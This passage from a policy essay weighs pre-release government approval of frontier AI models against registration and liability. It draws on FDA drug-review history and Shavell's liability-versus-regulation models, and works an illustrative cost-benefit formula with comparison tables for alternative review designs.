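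If developers choose and pay private verifiers, a strict verifier could lose customers. The law could reduce this problem by having the regulator assign verifiers. An earlier bipartisan bill would have had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, license the verifiers, and would have penalised developers $1 million per violation. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that these audits could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Safety groups answered that going without the audits would be riskier. Confidentiality rules could address much of NetChoice's objection, but each additional organisation with access to a model gives thieves another target.

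*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's comments on one plan for regulating frontier models, points out that the country would have to build a network of private assessors from nothing. Because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent. The institute also warns that a requirement to pass CAISI's tests would have force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

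A regulator might need only a few review teams. If five developers each submitted six models or major updates a year, and each review took one team 30 days, three teams could handle all 30 reviews. But competitors often release models close together. If all five developers submitted a model in the same week, two would wait a month for their reviews to start. The teams would also need enough computing power to test each model thoroughly, and salaries high enough to keep experts from leaving for the companies they examine.

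### What happens when the deadline comes first

American drug law shows how much a deadline can matter. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a poisonous chemical used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but allowed sales to begin if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

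The rule that let a company sell a new drug unless the FDA objected in time nearly failed with thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept it off the US market by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the review period. In 1962 Congress sensibly decided not to depend again on a careful official to make up for a weak rule. It extended the review period to 180 days and required the FDA to approve a drug before anyone could sell it.

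For AI, the June order sets a 30-day limit but no legal consequence when the time runs out, so the developer may formally proceed but must guess whether the government will object by other means. Chemicals regulators have tried clearing products by default when the regulator did not respond in time, which let products through unexamined. They have also tried requiring a finding before clearance, which led to long queues.

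AI regulators have a third option because developers can release many models in stages. If the evaluators had not finished by the deadline, the developer could offer the model to a limited group of vetted users while testing continued. The regulator could extend the review once, with written reasons, and a court could order it to decide if it missed the extended deadline. A limited release would not work for open-weight models, because a single vetted user could leak the weights. Those models should wait for a decision, so the regulator should review them first.

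### The case against approval

Opponents argue that delay would help foreign competitors. Stratfor warned that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and give Chinese developers an advantage. The five senators shared this worry, but they asked for a clear public framework because they feared that "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" would push customers towards cheaper, more predictable Chinese models. A business can plan around a 30-day review that it knows is coming, unlike the overnight loss of a model.

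The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, objects more strongly that any choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. The June shutdown gives this fear some support. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal tests or agreed thresholds. The government's poor relations with Anthropic also made it hard to tell whether officials were acting out of hostility or concern for safety. But Congress had not created an approval regime when the shutdown happened, so refusing to create one does not remove the danger. A law requiring published standards, written reasons and quick access to a court would make abuse harder. If courts treat a model's output as protected speech, the Constitution may require safeguards like these.

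The institute prefers voluntary testing. Anthropic and OpenAI have given CAISI access to models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers have since agreed to do the same. Developers could share models with important new abilities a few weeks before release. This would be cheap, require no new law and could start at once. However, a developer racing its competitors has the most reason to skip a test when it expects a bad result, and CAISI could not stop it from releasing the model.

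Approval could also protect the largest companies from competition, because they can afford lawyers and testing staff and often help to write the rules. The secret framework is already an example. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House previewed it with selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the administration to publish it. Publishing it would remove that advantage with almost no drawback. A threshold high enough to exempt small developers would further reduce the largest companies' advantage, but efficient developers could then build dangerous models without review.

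Approval requirements would be hardest on developers of open-weight models. They can't promise to monitor users, fix a released copy or withdraw it, so they couldn't meet many of the conditions that a regulator could set for a hosted model. A regulator that required everyone to meet those conditions would in effect ban powerful open models, including ones that researchers use to study safety. It could instead ask whether a model would still be acceptable after someone had removed its safeguards. Many open models would pass that test, and review before release matters most for the ones that would fail.

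## When review before release is worth its cost

Every developer pays for review before release, including those whose models would never have harmed anyone. A court or regulator that waits for harm deals only with the models that cause it, but may act too late. Economists have studied this choice mostly by comparing safety rules with liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes.

### Safety rules and lawsuits

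In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Steven Shavell imagines firms that can spend money to make an accident less likely. The harm an accident would do varies from firm to firm, and each firm knows how much harm its own would do. The regulator knows only how that harm is distributed across all firms, so it must set one standard for everyone. That standard is too strict for firms whose accidents would do less harm and too lax for those whose accidents would do more.

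Under liability, each firm chooses its own level of care, and the more dangerous firms generally take more care. But a firm can't pay more than it owns, and its victims may never sue. If an accident would cause harm h, the firm has assets y, and the chance of a lawsuit is q, the firm acts as if the harm were q × min(h, y). A firm with $60,000 in assets and a 50 percent chance of being sued treats $100,000 of harm as if it were $30,000, so it spends too little on care.

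In Shavell's example, the harm a firm could cause ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best single standard makes every firm spend $86.12 on care. If firms have $70,000 and face a 65 percent chance of a lawsuit, liability alone works better than that standard. Combining the two works better still, and the standard can then fall to $76 because the more dangerous firms will exceed it to avoid paying damages. If firms have $60,000 and face a 50 percent chance of a lawsuit, the standard works better than liability, and combining them adds no benefit because the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to make any firm exceed the standard.

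A companion paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), adds administrative costs to the comparison. These favour liability, since court cases are needed only if harm occurs, and so does developers' better knowledge of their own models. But Shavell's two reasons for acting in advance may apply to AI, since a disaster could cost more than the developer owns and victims may be unable to trace the harm to a particular model.

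Later research mostly supports combining light advance rules with liability. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, show that uncertainty makes negligence lawsuits inefficient on their own. A safety standard can correct this, and it should be lower than if it were the only safeguard. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, point out that the risk of court errors discourages useful businesses. Meeting a standard set in advance could reduce or, in some cases, remove a firm's liability. Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, conclude that where a government requires authorisation, it should be lenient.

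Legal scholars disagree about how this applies to AI. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer et al., 2023) proposes making liability the main tool and dividing it between developers and the businesses that use their models. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) cites scholars who prefer rules set in advance, partly because an AI system may be hard to control once it exists. The earlier Senate draft that Stan described would have combined liability with rules set in advance.

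### A model of AI release

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) point out in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that developers may sincerely believe their products are safer than other people think, a problem Shavell's basic model leaves out. Damages won't deter a developer that never expects to pay them. A tax could in theory correct for this optimism, but the regulator can't observe what the developer believes, and the developer would pay less tax by pretending to be worried.

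Their solution has two stages. In the first, the regulator allows full release if the expected harm to others is small compared with the benefit to users, and otherwise limits the model to a test group. In the second, the regulator uses the test results to decide whether to approve the model or order its withdrawal. Anthropic's voluntary decision to restrict the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 resembled the first stage.

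Guerreiro and colleagues also consider a release that nobody can reverse, in which case the regulator should allow the model only if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. But a developer can often host a model for a test group before publishing its weights, so the regulator may still be able to learn something about the model first.

The case for approval follows partly from this model's assumptions that developers are never more worried than society and that the regulator acts on society's beliefs. The model provides a good argument against relying on damages alone when developers are too optimistic, but it can't show how often that happens.

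### A worked comparison

A simple calculation can show when adding review before release to an existing register is worth its cost. The values below are invented for illustration, with money in millions of dollars. The last column shows how far each value can change, with the others fixed, before review is no longer worth its cost.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Review stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
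| p | Chance that a model is dangerous | 0.02 | Below about 0.018 |
| L | Harm from a dangerous model if nothing is done | 1,000 | Below about 917 |
| s | Share of that harm a register averts by speeding the response | 0.3 | Above about 0.36 |
| d | Share of dangerous models that review catches | 0.5 | Below about 0.46 |
| f | Share of safe models that review wrongly refuses | 0.05 | Above about 0.057 |
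| B | Benefit lost with each wrongful refusal | 80 | Above about 92 |
| D | Cost of delay per model | 2 | Above about 2.6 |
| c | Administrative cost per model | 0.5 | Above about 1.1 |

With a register alone, the expected harm per model is p·L·(1−s), or 14. Review removes the share d of it. In return, society loses the benefits of the safe models that reviewers refuse, and pays for delay and administration. Adding review therefore pays when

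p·L·d·(1−s) > (1−p)·f·B + D + c

The left side is 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 7. The right side is 0.98 × 0.05 × 80 + 2 + 0.5 = 6.42. Review is therefore worth it by $0.58 million per model, but a modest change in any value except the administrative cost would reverse this result.

If officials can withdraw a model easily, a register might avert 60 percent of the harm instead of 30 percent. The gain from review then falls to 4, well below its cost. Nobody can recall open weights, so a register could avert almost none of the harm from them, and the gain from review rises to 10. If a register averts 30 percent of the harm but tests catch only a quarter of dangerous models, the gain is 3.5.

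The calculation assumes that s and d are independent, so a register would avert the same share of harm from the models review catches as from those it misses. This may be wrong. Suppose a register averts half the harm from the models that review would have caught, because their faults are obvious, but only a tenth of the harm from the others. The average is still 30 percent, but review gains only 5. If the two figures are swapped, it gains 9.

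False assurance is a further drawback of review when potential victims can affect their own exposure to harm. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* examines this situation. In the example, the models that review misses cause expected harm of 7. If approval makes that harm 20 percent worse, the gain from review falls by 1.4, to 5.6, which is less than the cost of review. An increase of just over 8 percent would cancel the advantage.

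### Which values are known for AI

The length of a delay is the easiest thing to observe. The government cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for a broad launch by 8 July, 12 days after its limited release, according to the Center for American Progress. Most customers went without Anthropic's two models for 19 days, until access began to return on 1 July, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The length of these waits doesn't measure the harm they did, because many customers could use an older model or a competitor's. A delay also hurts a developer less if its rivals face the same wait, though the public still gets every improvement later.

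Administrative costs are fairly predictable and may fall. *Automated Compliance* (2026) predicts that AI will take over some of the paperwork, and suggests rules that take effect only once AI can do most of it. This would help small developers, but dangerous models might appear before the rules take effect.

A regulator could estimate d by hiding known dangers in test models and counting how many its reviewers find, but this would measure only how well they find dangers somebody had already thought of. Estimating f is harder because nobody can observe whether a refused model would have been safe after release. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, expect regulators to be too cautious when they care more about consumers than about companies' profits, so f might be higher than an agency believes.

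The largest dispute is over p and L. In a letter published by ARI (2026), groups including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute told the Senate in September that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", and asked for mandatory independent evaluation before deployment, including internal use. If L is $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the gain from review is 70, and neither delay nor paperwork matters much. On the other side, the title of the Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) implies that d is close to zero.

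AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* points out that developers still can't predict or eliminate their models' false statements, so it is unclear how a government could certify a model as safe. This is a fair objection to a general promise of safety, but a weaker one to a test for a single serious ability, such as hacking.

US agencies must analyse the costs and benefits of large regulations, as *Could regulatory cost-benefit analysis stop frontier AI* explains, so a federal regulator might have to publish its own estimates. Disagreement about the probability of harm (p) or its size (L) would matter less than disagreement about their product, which is the expected harm. A 2 percent chance of $1 billion in harm and a 0.02 percent chance of $100 billion give almost the same answer, unless the public wants extra protection against the worst outcomes.

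### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats p as fixed, but review can lower it. A developer that expects a serious examination may fix its model before applying, or not apply at all, which avoids the harm without the reviewer catching anything. Review can also deter good applicants, and the products lost this way would not appear among the refusals.

Filings can also improve later decisions by showing which kinds of AI model cause trouble. But penalties can discourage developers from looking for danger. In Figueroa and colleagues' model, a firm that investigates possible harms has less to spend on making its product succeed. If regulators would allow a product whose harm is unknown, finding the harm only gets the firm fined. If they would ban it, disclosing the findings can get the product onto the market, but the firm has no reason to investigate if a fine takes all the profit.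 Figueroa and colleagues assume that regulators can't act before sale, so their model doesn't test approval directly. Their result is still a reason not to fine AI developers heavily for what they honestly report.

The reviewer may also treat some companies worse than others, as opponents of approval such as the Cato Institute (2026) warn. Reviewers who passed powerful firms and refused their rivals could have the same average d and f as honest reviewers. The formula would then give the same result for both, even though the biased reviewers would harm competition and might let the most dangerous models through.

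### Cheaper designs between registration and approval

A government can also review fewer models, or interfere with them less. The next table uses the same method to compare several designs with a register alone. The figures are again illustrative, in millions of dollars per registered model.

| Design | Assumption | Harm averted | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for every model | Values as before | 7.00 | 6.42 | 0.58 |
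| Compulsory test, no power to block | Developers heed half of the warnings, right or wrong | 3.50 | 4.46 | −0.96 |
| Registration with a power to stop | d = 0.3, f = 0.02, D = 0.2 | 4.20 | 2.27 | 1.93 |
| Approval for a random fifth | No effect on developers' behaviour | 1.40 | 1.28 | 0.12 |
| Approval for a random fifth, with deterrence | p falls to 0.018 for all models | 2.66 | 1.29 | 1.37 |
| Approval for the riskiest fifth | p = 0.08 in that fifth, 0.005 in the rest | 5.60 | 1.24 | 4.36 |

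The compulsory test resembles the plan the Institute for Security and Technology commented on, in which the evaluator could not block a model and the developer could release it if the deadline passed. The test does badly here because every developer still waits, but only some act on the result. If the test ran alongside preparations for launch and caused no delay, the net gain would rise to 1.04.

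If officials have the power to stop a release, but developers can go ahead unless officials object, officials catch fewer dangerous models than they would under a full review, but most developers face little delay. In the example, this design is worthwhile even if officials catch only one dangerous model in six. It depends on officials having time to read the filing and the authority to demand more information.

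The Center for American Progress would make any such restriction temporary and subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Developers also need to know when a decision is final. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study activities that are costly to undo but reveal their effects only once they begin, and identify when a regulator should commit not to reopen its decision.

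Reviewing a random fifth of models reduces the benefits and burdens of review by the same proportion. Random review becomes much more useful if the chance of selection changes how every developer behaves. If a developer can save $1 million by skipping a safety test and has a one-in-five chance of an audit that would reveal it, the fine must exceed $5 million to make cheating unprofitable. Officials could also audit filings after release. This would deter false statements without delaying anyone, but it would come too late to stop an open-weight model.

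Review above a risk threshold does best in the table because it concentrates the expense on the models most likely to be dangerous. Reviewing the other four fifths would lose about $4.7 million per model. The result depends on how well officials can sort the models. If they sort no better than chance, the net gain falls to 0.12, the same as for random selection without deterrence. A register can improve the sorting if developers must file each model's abilities, safeguards and intended release, and officials check enough filings to deter developers from making a dangerous model look routine.
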